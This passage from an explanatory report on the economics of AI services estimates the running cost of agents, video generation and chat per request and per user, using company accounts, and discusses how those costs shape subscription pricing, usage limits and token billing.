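The two sides are mostly describing different customers. As Epoch says, someone who is happy with the mathematics a model could do in April 2025 now pays much less for it. But customers who always want the best available model pay for long outputs each year, because the newest abilities tend to come with them. A chatbot company has both kinds of customer, and neither side's evidence shows how many will move on to harder requests as the old ones become cheap.

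In December 2025, Ord extended the argument to agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He used a chart from METR, which measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI agent can complete, and divided the cost of running each agent by the hours a person would need for the same work. At their most economical, the agents cost from 40 cents to $40 per hour of human work, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete half the time.

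Ord warned that the price estimates for OpenAI's models were probably too high, since METR had based them on o1, an older and more expensive model. His method is also likely to overstate the cost of a typical task. It divides a spending limit by the length of task an agent completes half the time, but the limit must be high enough to cover the few much longer tasks that the agent also completes.

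A request may also cost more simply because the task is larger. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, would count spending as inference scaling only when it rises relative to what a person would charge for the same work. An agent that costs $1 for an hour's work and $8 for a day's work is no worse value on the longer job. But a company selling subscriptions at a flat price still pays eight times as much to serve the second request.

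### Images, sound and video

Most image and video generators are diffusion models. They start with random noise and run the whole picture through a neural network perhaps 20 to 50 times, removing a little of the noise each time, until the picture fits the user's description. A video model does this to all the frames of a clip together, so that objects stay consistent from frame to frame.

To limit the work, the model operates on a compressed version of the clip, cut into small patches. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, give the number of patches for WAN2.1, a widely used open model:

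> patches = (1 + frames ÷ 4) × (height ÷ 16) × (width ÷ 16)

An 81-frame clip of 720 by 1,280 pixels, which lasts a little over five seconds, has 76,500 patches. In each step the model compares every patch with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of patches. Doubling the clip's length roughly quadruples the work, and doubling both height and width multiplies it by about 16. Doubling the number of steps only doubles the work. Delavande and colleagues checked these predictions on an H100 and found errors of 2% for steps and 7% to 14% for length and resolution.

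The square law may not hold for all models. *Predict to Skip* (2026), which proposes a way to skip some of the computation, found that the time to make a clip with HunyuanVideo, another open model, grew almost in proportion to the number of frames.

Batching should save much less on video than on text, because a chip making even one video is already busy with arithmetic.

Delavande and colleagues timed seven open models at their default settings. At $2 an hour for the H100, five of them cost:

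| Model | Clip | GPU time | Cost per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 1.6 seconds, 512 × 512 | 0.7 seconds | $0.0004 |
| LTX-Video | 5 seconds, 512 × 704 | 9.7 seconds | $0.005 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 6 seconds, 480 × 720 | 2 minutes | $0.07 |
| WAN2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | 5.4 seconds, 720 × 1,280 | 7 minutes | $0.23 |
| WAN2.1, 14 billion parameters | 5.4 seconds, 720 × 1,280 | 31 minutes | $1.04 |

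The LTX-Video clip costs about 20 times as much as DeepSeek's 500-token reply in the previous section, and the larger WAN2.1 clip costs 4,000 times as much. The researchers used the public version of WAN2.1 without the shortcuts its developers recommend, so a commercial provider could make the clip for less. They did not judge the quality of the clips.

A single image has far fewer patches than a video. Delavande and colleagues estimated that a short clip from the smaller WAN2.1 takes about 30 times as much energy as an image and 2,000 times as much as a piece of text, though the image and text figures come from an older study. If GPU time follows the same ratio, an image costs a little under a cent. But *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found a 20-fold difference in energy between image models. It also measured 26 kilojoules to 1.16 megajoules per video, or about 7 to 320 watt-hours. One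 video model used more energy than another with nearly three times as many parameters, largely because the smaller model ran at a higher resolution.

Sound holds much less information than moving pictures. If a model represents each second of speech with 50 tokens, ten seconds take 500 tokens, as many as the email reply. Delavande and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much sound adds to the cost of commercial video generators.

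### Sora

OpenAI tried to build a social network on generated video. Its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced the model on 30 September, together with an app where people could make short clips with sound and scroll through other people's.

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI, roughly estimated the cost. They started from the almost seven million videos a day that users were making in November, when downloads peaked, and assumed that the number of videos followed the number of weekly users, which gave 330 million videos in total. They valued these at OpenAI's API price of 10 cents a second, assumed an average length of ten seconds and took off a 20% profit. This gives $275 million, which they round to about $250 million, or around 80 cents a video. They consider the total minor beside the rest of OpenAI's spending on inference. Each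 of these assumptions could be well off, especially the profit, since OpenAI hasn't published what a video costs it.

Forbes magazine had published a much higher estimate in 2025. According to Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*, the magazine put the total at around $15 million a day, and an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald told it that a ten-second clip might cost $1.30. Together, those figures would mean 11.5 million videos a day, well above the peak figure that Sevilla and colleagues use. The cost per clip is more plausible, since Sacra's *Why Sora failed* equates it to about 40 minutes of GPU time, close to the 31 minutes that the larger WAN2.1 took for a shorter clip. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, said at the end of October 2025 that its economics were "completely unsustainable".

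Monthly downloads then fell from about 3.3 million in November to about 1 million in February, according to Sacra. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and it did so on 26 April. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) reported that the closure also ended a $1 billion deal with Disney.

Cost was not the only reason OpenAI shut down its Sora video app, but the company mentioned growing demand for computing power when explaining the decision to Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that all the leading AI companies were short of computing power. That shortage creates the opportunity cost Thompson described, since a GPU that spends 40 minutes on a free clip isn't serving a paying customer. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported on a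 plan to bring back the model, which OpenAI had dropped along with other "server-intensive" projects.

Streaming a stored video costs far less than generating a new one. Suppose a ten-second clip takes 6 megabytes and sending data costs one cent per gigabyte. Each viewing then costs $0.00006, so the 80 cents that one Sora clip cost to make would pay for about 13,000 viewings of a stored clip.

Generated clips are also cheap to stream once they exist. A generated clip is closer to an ordinary film than to a chat reply, because many people can watch the same one, but its cost has to be low enough for the audience it finds. If a feed earned half a cent from each advertisement and showed one after every ten clips, an 80-cent clip would need 1,600 viewings to cover its cost, and a clip that only its maker watches would never do so.

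### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper to use, people often use more of it, so the total cost falls less than the price or even rises. Economists call this the rebound effect. In AI services, it can take the form of more requests, longer outputs or a shift to more expensive kinds of request.

Suppose a subscriber gets 100 ordinary chat replies a month, which cost 63 cents at the prices above. A year later, every price has fallen fivefold, so the same replies cost 13 cents. If the subscriber has also started giving the service five 40-step agent tasks a month, those add 50 cents and bring the monthly total back to 63 cents.

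Total token use is growing fast. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its API in October 2026, 40% more than three months earlier. That is about 46 trillion a day, and if growth continued at that rate, the volume would almost quadruple in a year. The number of people using the Gemini app grew by a little over half in the past year, but the comparison is suggestive at best, since API traffic comes from other companies' products and not from the app. Gemini 4 Neon alone, launched on 18 November, had passed 100 trillion tokens by 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026).

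Token totals are a poor measure of cost, however, because agents account for a growing share of them and mostly resend old text. About 95% of the tokens in the 40-step task are cached input. With cached input again priced at a tenth of the ordinary rate, Neon's 100 trillion tokens would cost about $54 million at list price if they all came from tasks like that, and $700 million if they all came from requests like the email reply.

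Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Falling prices have therefore not been enough so far to shrink its overall bill. These sums include training, and Anthropic has far more customers than it did in 2023, so they don't show how much each user costs.

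## Running cost per user in the companies' accounts

Serving one request can cost from a few hundredths of a cent to several dollars, and outsiders don't know how many cheap and expensive requests a company handles. Company accounts avoid this problem because they cover all requests. But companies record computing costs on different lines and count users differently, so comparing their costs per user takes care.

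### The 2023 estimates

The claim that AI costs far more than search dates from the months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search, though he expected the cost to fall quickly. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley put the cost of a Google search at about a fifth of a cent, so an AI exchange at ten times that would cost about two cents.

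SemiAnalysis published a much lower estimate the same month. It assumed that 13 million people used ChatGPT each day and got 15 replies each, or 195 million replies in total. It calculated that OpenAI needed about 29,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs to produce them, at a cost of $694,444 a day, or about $1 per GPU-hour. The daily cost works out to 0.36 cents per reply, less than twice Morgan Stanley's figure for a search.

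SemiAnalysis assumed that Google handled 320,000 searches a second, or about 10 trillion a year, while Morgan Stanley assumed 3.3 trillion a year. Google said in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion a year.

There is now better evidence of what AI services cost to run. DeepSeek's figure of 0.026 cents for a 500-token reply and its input is about an eighth of Morgan Stanley's estimate of the cost of a search. In 2026 OpenAI's audited accounts leaked and Anthropic filed a prospectus, but Google still hasn't published the cost of a search.

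### Four social networks

The table gives rounded figures from the companies' results for 2025, with users averaged over the four quarters. Meta and Snap count daily users, Pinterest counts monthly users, and Reddit publishes both daily and weekly numbers.

| Company | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross margin | Average users | Revenue per user | Cost of revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
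| Meta | $201 billion | $36 billion | 82% | 3.5 billion daily | $57 | $10.30 |
| Snap | $5.9 billion | $2.7 billion | 55% | 470 million daily | $12.60 | $5.70 |
| Reddit | $2.2 billion | $0.19 billion | 91% | 114 million daily | $19 | $1.70 |
| Pinterest | $4.2 billion | $0.84 billion | 80% | 590 million monthly | $7.10 | $1.40 |

Only part of these costs is computing. Snap, which gives the most detail, has reported infrastructure costs of a little over 80 cents per daily user per quarter, or about $3.40 a year. The annual total is $1.6 billion, roughly 60% of its cost of revenue. Most of the rest goes to advertising partners and to the publishers and creators whose material appears beside the advertisements. Snap rents its computing from Google and Amazon, so the $3.40 includes their profit.

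Meta runs most of its own data centres. Its cost of revenue is largely their depreciation, electricity, network capacity and staff, but it also includes payments to partners and the cost of the headsets and glasses it sells. Meta doesn't publish the split, so $10.30 per daily user is an upper limit on the computing costs in this accounting line. That figure also includes the cost of running Meta's AI assistant. Reddit and Pinterest rent their servers, and hosting is the largest item in their cost of revenue.

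A user of one social network can therefore cost six times as much to serve as a user of another. Reddit's pages are mostly text, while Meta stores and sends a lot of video and runs large ranking models to choose what to show. Meta can afford this because it earns three times as much per daily user as Reddit.

### Alphabet and the cost of search

Alphabet had about $403 billion in revenue in 2025, and its cost of revenue was about $163 billion. About $60 billion of that cost was traffic acquisition, which is what Google pays Apple, browser makers and websites to send it searches and show its advertisements. The other $103 billion covers data centres, payments to YouTube's creators, the phones Google sells and running its cloud business. Alphabet does not report how much of this belongs to search or how many people use search.

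The accounts give a rough upper limit on the cost of a search. If search had caused the entire $103 billion, each of the more than 5 trillion searches would have cost at most about 2 cents. The true figure must be far lower, since YouTube and the cloud business account for much of that sum. Search brought in about $225 billion, or at most 4.5 cents per search.

Google has added AI-written answers to many results pages since 2023, when some analysts expected such answers to consume much of its profit. Alphabet's gross margin rose from about 55% in 2022 to about 60% in 2025, so the answers have not been expensive enough to lower the company's overall margin. The rise is weak evidence about what the answers cost, however, because the cloud business grew a lot over the same period and traffic payments fell as a share of revenue.

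### OpenAI's cost per user

Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times also verified. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, a gross margin of 43%. In 2024 its revenue was $3.7 billion and its cost of revenue was $2.65 billion, a margin of 28%.

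OpenAI counts ChatGPT's users by the week. It had about 300 million in December 2024, and Sevilla and colleagues put the number at around 900 million a year later. If growth was steady, the average was about 600 million:

> revenue per weekly user = $13.07 billion ÷ 600 million = $21.80 a year
>
> cost of revenue per weekly user = $7.5 billion ÷ 600 million = $12.50 a year

An average of 500 million users would raise the cost per user to $15, and 700 million would lower it to $10.70. Both figures include the cost of serving businesses that use OpenAI's models through the API, whose own customers aren't counted as ChatGPT users.

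The same calculation for 2024, with an average of roughly 200 million weekly users, gives a cost of about $13 per user and revenue of $18.50. OpenAI's cost per user hardly changed in a year when the price of a given level of ability was falling several-fold, which is consistent with people moving to longer and harder requests. The margin improved because revenue per user rose.

### Where OpenAI books its free users

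Sevilla and colleagues estimated a margin of about 30%, with a range of 25% to 45%. The 43% in the accounts is higher than their estimate but just inside the range. They started from a reported margin of 33% on inference, which implies that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion answering requests in 2025, and then added other equipment costs.

The Information reported that about $4.5 billion of this spending went on paying customers, which leaves around $4 billion for free users. Counting only the spending on paying customers, each dollar of revenue would have cost 34 cents to earn, a margin of 66%. Including free users would have lowered the margin to about 35%. The margin in OpenAI's accounts is between the two, most likely because the company books some of its free users' computing outside cost of revenue.

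Companies usually treat free samples as marketing, and OpenAI's free service is its main advertisement for the paid one. OpenAI's sales and marketing expenses rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues had already suspected that the heavy marketing spending reported for early 2025 included inference costs for free users.

If all $4 billion is in marketing, cost of revenue has $3 billion left after the $4.5 billion for paying customers. Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI and supplies much of its computing, also takes a share of its revenue. According to Sevilla and colleagues, the usual accounting rules would put that share in cost of revenue. They use a rate of about 20%, which neither company had confirmed. That share comes to $2.6 billion, leaving $0.4 billion for things like payment processing and customer support. Marketing would have $1.7 billion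 left, a believable increase on 2024.

This adds up, but Zitron's figures for what OpenAI paid Microsoft do not fit it well. Microsoft's 2025 charges included $6.05 billion under cost of revenue and only $0.53 billion under sales and marketing. If free users' computing was in marketing, OpenAI must have bought about $3.5 billion of that computing from other suppliers. It signed up several that year, but sending nearly all the free users to them would be odd.

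Alternatively, most of the cost of computing for free users may be included in cost of revenue, which would explain the large Microsoft charge. But then Microsoft's share of revenue must be recorded elsewhere, and OpenAI must have spent over $4 billion on ordinary marketing, about four times as much as the year before. The published figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

The cost per user depends little on where the company books the computing, since it pays for it either way. The company spent $8.5 billion on inference for all users, or about $14 a year for the average weekly user. About 5% of users had a subscription in mid-2025. If that share held all year, the other 570 million cost about $7 each for the year, or 58 cents a month.

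### Weekly and daily users

The gap between OpenAI's $14 per weekly user and Meta's $10.30 per daily user would be wider if both figures used the same unit. A person who opens an app once a week counts as one weekly user and, on average, as one seventh of a daily user. Any service has more weekly users than daily users, so its cost per weekly user is lower than its cost per daily user.

Reddit can be compared with ChatGPT on weekly users. It averaged about 430 million of them in 2025, nearly four times its daily number, so its cost of revenue per weekly user was about 45 cents. ChatGPT cost roughly 30 times as much per weekly user. Comparing ChatGPT with Meta and Snap requires a guess at its daily users. If half of its weekly users opened it on any given day, OpenAI spent about $28 on inference per daily user, nearly three times Meta's cost of revenue per daily user and five times Snap's.

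Even $28 is less than half of what Meta earns from the average daily user, so a company with Meta's advertising business could pay for ChatGPT's computing and have money left over.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results on 2 November. Anthropic defines compute efficiency as revenue divided by everything it spends on computing and infrastructure. This ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter, according to Tully's *Anthropic’s S-1, by the numbers* (2026), and 1.72 in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

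The figures are easier to compare with the other companies' when inverted to show computing cost per dollar of revenue. The first row comes from Parekh's *AI*, a newsletter commentary on the prospectus.

| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $2.51 |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
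| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $0.58 |

The computing column includes research, so one minus the last column is a lower limit on the gross margin if computing is the only cost counted. Even if Anthropic had used every chip to serve customers in the third quarter, it would have kept 42 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for computing.

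The ratio worsened in the third quarter largely because Anthropic ran short of capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. That was about half of the quarter's computing bill. If the ratio had stayed at 2.08, the bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower. If the price difference explains all of that, the short-term computing cost about 50% more than it would have on long-term contracts.

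This probably doesn't explain the whole change, since Anthropic also cut prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new models and discounts for large customers reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Still, a company that has run out of its own capacity pays the short-term price to serve each additional customer, and that price was well above the average in its accounts.

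### The 85% margin

Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of revenue for the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion, on revenue of $16.28 billion. That is a gross margin of 85.3%, which matches the figure in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, published by The Information in late October. Anthropic's cost of revenue was 15 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 18 cents for Meta and 57 cents for OpenAI.

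The figure leaves out most of the company's computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the half-year, of which at most 27% could have been in cost of revenue. Kahn describes a further $9.7 billion as computing for research, but that is more than the company's whole computing bill, so it is probably the entire research budget, including salaries.

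Some of Anthropic's computing outside cost of revenue may also have served users. Claude has a free version, and OpenAI's accounts show how much a company's margin can depend on how it classifies the cost of serving free users. If all of Anthropic's computing counted as serving cost, its margin for the half-year would fall to 45%. The true margin on serving all users, including free ones, is between 45% and 85%, and probably nearer 85%, because research takes a large share of computing at every leading AI company.

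Kahn reports that the company's cost of revenue rose 135% in a year, which implies that it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that half was $1.16 billion, so the margin was about 12%. Revenue has since grown 14-fold and cost of revenue 2.35-fold, so the cost of earning a dollar fell to a sixth of what it had been. Cheaper serving, machines running closer to capacity and customers choosing more expensive models could each account for a good part of this. Any change in which computing the company counts as cost of revenue would also affect the comparison.

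Anthropic's accounting for sales through other companies' clouds also raises its margin. Before the prospectus became public, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explained that Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay through Amazon, Microsoft or Google as revenue, and books the cloud company's share as sales and marketing. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and the computing costs $15. Anthropic's method gives a margin of 85%, while counting only the $80 it receives would give 81%.

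### Anthropic's cost per customer

Anthropic doesn't publish its number of weekly users, so the calculation above for ChatGPT can't be repeated for Claude. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and each may provide Claude to thousands of employees or millions of its own customers. Sacra reports that 11,900 large customers brought in $26.1 billion over the year to September, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers brought in the other 26% of revenue, roughly $9 billion, or $230 each.

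If smaller customers cost Anthropic 15 cents per dollar of revenue to serve, the same as its customers overall, it spends about $34 a year on each. Heavy users of flat-rate plans could cost much more per dollar than businesses that pay by the token. Even $34 is over three times Meta's cost per daily user and more than twice OpenAI's cost per weekly user. Anthropic's cost per dollar of revenue is still the lowest of the three, because nearly all of its revenue comes from people who pay for the computing they use.

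### Contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel

A company's cost per user also depends on how many users it has when payments for its computing capacity come due. Tully counts seven large computing contracts, worth $630 billion in total, in the first version of Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that amount, or $441 billion. By the November amendment, its total purchase commitments and leases had reached $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

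According to Sacra, Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026 and about $447.5 billion in total before 2031, an average of about $105 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. The payments aren't strictly comparable with revenue, because some are for equipment whose cost the company will spread over several years. But at the third quarter's ratio of revenue to computing expense, 1.72, a computing expense of $105 billion a year would need revenue of about $180 billion.

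Williams (2026) writes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic will easily pay for its commitments if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for Claude Code and its other products is nearly saturated. Its revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third.

The contracts are partly meant to lower the cost of serving each customer. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace the expensive short-term computing with its own dedicated infrastructure as that infrastructure becomes available.

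But a drop in sales would hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt a social network. If revenue fell by half and the bill for capacity stayed the same, Meta's cost of revenue would rise from 18 to 36 cents per dollar of sales, leaving it a large gross profit. Anthropic's computing costs would rise from 58 cents to $1.16 per dollar, so it would lose money even before paying salaries.

### The size of the gap

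OpenAI is the best AI company for an overall comparison because its service is the most like a free consumer website. The per-request and per-minute figures require further assumptions.

Researchers at OpenAI counted about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, from some 700 million users. That rate is equivalent to about 940 billion messages a year. Dividing the $8.5 billion spent on inference by that number gives 0.9 cents per message, which is too high for an ordinary chat because the $8.5 billion also covered API customers, coding agents and Sora. Dividing the $4 billion spent on free users by the same number gives a lower limit of 0.4 cents per free user's message, since free users sent only some of the messages.

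If a Meta user spends an hour a day across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, each minute of use costs Meta 0.05 cents. The average ChatGPT user sends 26 messages a week. If reading an answer and writing the next message takes a minute, that user spends 22 hours a year on the service, and each minute costs OpenAI about 1 cent.

| Measure | OpenAI | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per request | 0.4 to 0.9 cents per message | 0.2 cents per Google search (Morgan Stanley, 2023) | 2 to 5 |
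| Per weekly user, per year | $14 | $0.45 at Reddit | about 30 |
| Per daily user, per year | $28, if half of weekly users come each day | $10.30 at Meta, $5.70 at Snap | 3 to 5 |
| Per minute | about 1 cent | 0.05 cents at Meta | about 20 |
| Per dollar of revenue | 65 cents | 9 cents at Reddit, 18 at Meta, 45 at Snap | 1.4 to 7 |

The cost gap per request between generative AI and search is smaller than Hennessy's tenfold estimate, and a short reply from an efficient model may cost no more than a search. But the search figure is an old estimate by outsiders and could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction. An agent task would cost hundreds of times as much as a search.

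The largest gaps, per weekly user and per minute, depend heavily on the choice of company and how long people take over a message. If a message takes three minutes instead of one, the cost ratio per minute falls from about 20 to 7. A minute with a chatbot is also not worth the same to a user as a minute on a feed. Someone might spend an hour scrolling through a feed but two minutes getting a chatbot to rewrite an email.

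Per dollar of revenue, the gap between OpenAI and Snap is small. Snap, an established advertising business with 470 million daily users, keeps 55 cents of each dollar after cost of revenue, while OpenAI keeps 43. Snap's computing costs take about 27 cents, and payments to publishers and partners make up most of the rest of its cost of revenue.

Free users show most clearly how much revenue matters. Each one costs OpenAI $7 a year, less than a daily user costs Meta. But Meta earns $57 a year from each daily user, while OpenAI earned almost nothing from its free users in 2025. It began showing advertisements to some of them in early 2026.

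## How running costs shape subscriptions, usage limits and advertising

Most people who pay for an AI assistant pay a flat monthly fee, often $20, as they would for an office program. Flat fees suit software because customers know the bill in advance, and because a novelist who uses a word processor ten hours a day costs its maker no more than someone who writes one letter a year.

An AI company pays for every extra request. At GPT-5's list prices, the 500-token email reply in the earlier examples costs 0.6 cents and the 40-step agent task costs 50 cents, so two people on the same plan can differ in cost by a factor of hundreds. *The Subsidy Era* (kamilkrauspe, 2026), a slide deck on changes in AI pricing, estimates that a single chat prompt costs about a cent, an interactive coding session $1 to $10, and an autonomous run of one to four hours about $100. The $100 figure is probably too high,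 because it prices all ten million tokens at $10 per million, although agents mostly reread cached text, which is cheaper. The 120-step task in the earlier table used over 15 million tokens and cost $2.69.

A flat fee also attracts the customers who cost the most to serve, since they gain the most from it, and once they have paid, another request costs them nothing. This matters little with chat, because people run out of questions, but it matters more with agents, which can work all night.

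### The break-even share of an allowance

Providers therefore attach an allowance to each plan. Let P be the monthly fee and V the value of the full allowance at list price. A subscriber who uses a share u of the allowance consumes tokens worth u × V. If the provider's margin on list prices is m, producing those tokens costs it (1 − m) × u × V. It breaks even when that cost equals the fee:

> u = P ÷ ((1 − m) × V)

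SemiAnalysis measured V in June 2026 by buying every paid plan that OpenAI and Anthropic sold to individuals and running long coding tasks on each until it reached the weekly limit. TechSpot reports that SemiAnalysis got about $8,000 worth of tokens a month from Anthropic's $200 plan, Claude Max 20x, and $14,000 from OpenAI's, ChatGPT Pro 20x. Many people had believed that the limit on a $200 plan was about $2,000 worth. Both plans have 20 times the allowance of the same company's $20 plan, so the $20 plans provided about $400 worth at Anthropic and $700 at OpenAI.

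The break-even shares that SemiAnalysis published fit a margin of 75%. The other two columns show how much they depend on that assumption.

| Plan | Fee | Allowance at list price | Break-even use, m = 60% | m = 75% | m = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | 12.5% | 20% | 50% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | 7.1% | 11.4% | 28.6% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 6.3% | 10% | 25% |
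| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 3.6% | 5.7% | 14.3% |

The share of the allowance that subscribers can use before a plan loses money is half as large on the $200 plans as on the $20 plans, because subscribers pay ten times as much for twenty times the allowance.

The lower percentages mainly show that OpenAI's allowance is larger, although TechSpot takes them to mean that OpenAI has the thinner margin. A subscriber to a plan with price P becomes unprofitable when their monthly use exceeds P ÷ (1 − m), whatever the allowance. With m at 75%, that is $80 of tokens on any $20 plan and $800 on any $200 plan. Someone who uses $60 of tokens a month is therefore profitable on both Claude Pro and ChatGPT Plus, although they have used 15% of the Claude allowance and only 9% of the ChatGPT one.

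At GPT-5's prices, $80 buys 12,800 of the email replies, or more than 400 a day, but only 160 of the 40-step agent tasks, or about seven each working day. Ordinary conversation will hardly ever make a $20 subscriber unprofitable, but a programmer's use of agents at work easily could.

### How much the test proves

The $14,000 is a list price, so OpenAI loses less than that on such a customer, as Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work* points out. If m is 75%, the tokens cost OpenAI $3,500 a month, and it loses $3,300 after the $200 fee. That loss still equals the monthly fees of sixteen or seventeen subscribers to the same plan.

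Only the companies know m, their margin on list prices. PitchBook's estimate for a leading model implied about 70%, and Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show 85% across all its sales, including subscriptions. If its subscriptions had a lower margin than that, its API sales must have had a higher one, and 90% on list prices would not be surprising. The margin on coding agents may also differ from the average, because cached input makes up so much of their bill.

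P can also be smaller than the advertised fee. If a customer subscribes through an app store that keeps 30%, OpenAI receives $14 of the $20, and the break-even share on Plus falls from 11.4% to 8%.

The test does not measure how much the typical subscriber uses, which matters most for whether the plans make money. Because cost is proportional to use, the formula also works for a group if u is the group's average use. Suppose that of every 100 ChatGPT Plus subscribers, 80 use 2% of the allowance, 15 use 10% and 5 use 60%. Average use is then 6.1%, and serving each subscriber costs an average of $10.70, a little over half the fee. If ten of the lightest users start using 60%, the average rises to 11.9% and the plan loses money.

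Tom's Guide says that typical users stay well under the break-even point. OpenAI's accounts loosely support this. In 2025 it spent about 34 cents of each dollar of revenue on answering paying customers' requests, which would be hard to achieve if it lost money on most subscribers. But that figure covers API sales as well as subscriptions, and it predates the rapid growth in coding agents in 2026.

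### Limits

A provider can't charge heavy users of a flat plan more, but it can reduce the plan's usage allowance, V. Halving the $14,000 allowance would double the break-even share to 11.4% and cut the largest possible loss per subscriber from $3,300 a month to $1,550. It would save nothing on subscribers who already use less than half of their allowance.

Anthropic had long limited how much a Claude subscriber could use in any five hours. That stops bursts of heavy use, but someone who runs agents day and night can reach the limit more than thirty times a week. In July 2025 the company announced weekly limits as well, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It said one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model.

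Usage limits also depend on how much hardware a company has. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. Willison (2026) notes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that Anthropic raised the limits for Claude Code, its programming agent, at the same time. More chips reduce the opportunity cost of serving subscribers on flat plans, which makes it worthwhile to attract customers with a more generous plan.

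The way a company measures use matters too. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used to allow 500 requests a month on its $20 plan, and each request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. A request therefore brought in 4 cents, or 8 if it counted as two, whether it changed one line or started a long agent task. In June 2025 Cursor began to limit computing instead of requests. Willison, in *Cursor*, quotes the company's explanation that the hardest requests cost "an order of magnitude more than simple ones".

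Cursor could absorb less usage per subscriber than OpenAI or Anthropic because it bought much of its computing from them. If a reseller pays list price, its m is zero, and it breaks even on a $20 plan when the customer has used $20 worth of tokens rather than $80. This is a good reason for such a company to build its own models, as Cursor has been doing.

### Billing by the token

Both leading companies have mostly stopped charging business customers a flat fee. In August 2025 Anthropic still described its Enterprise plan as including enough use for a typical working day. Willison found that the plan now costs $20 a month per employee, plus API prices for all usage. A spokesperson dated the change to November 2025, but existing customers learned of it only when they renewed their contracts.

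On 2 April 2026, OpenAI began charging for Codex, its programming agent, in credits instead of by the message. As far as Willison could tell, the credit rates match API prices exactly. Existing Enterprise customers moved to credits on 23 April. Individual plans also switched, but SemiAnalysis found two months later that they had kept large allowances. GitHub, the Microsoft company that makes the coding assistant Copilot, announced in April that all Copilot plans would move to credits on 1 June, according to kamilkrauspe.

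Willison's own use shows how much token billing is worth to the providers. Over 30 days he used about $1,200 of tokens on Anthropic's $100 plan and $980 on OpenAI's, and he considers himself only a moderately heavy user. With m at 75%, the two companies spent about $545 to serve him and received $200. If he had worked for a business customer billed by the token, they would have received $2,180 and kept $1,635 after computing costs. Heavy users, who lose providers the most money on flat-rate plans, are the most profitable under token billing.

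Willison thinks this is the main source of revenue. He calculates that covering $1 trillion of infrastructure would take one to two billion subscribers paying $10 to $20 a month for four years. The real number would be higher, because he counts revenue without subtracting running costs.

The businesses now carry the risk of unpredictable bills. Uber's technology chief said the company had used up its entire 2026 AI budget within a few months, mainly on Claude Code. Its operating chief said it was hard to link that spending to more useful features for customers. Willison plays down such stories, arguing that nobody setting a budget in 2025 could have known how good coding agents would become. TechSpot reports that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also pulled back from encouraging heavy AI use among their staff.

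### Cheaper plans and dearer models

The companies have also added both cheaper and more expensive plans. OpenAI's Go plan costs $8 a month in the United States, has smaller allowances than Plus, and carries advertisements. If m is 75%, the fee alone covers the cost of tokens with a list price of $32, which is plenty for someone who only chats.

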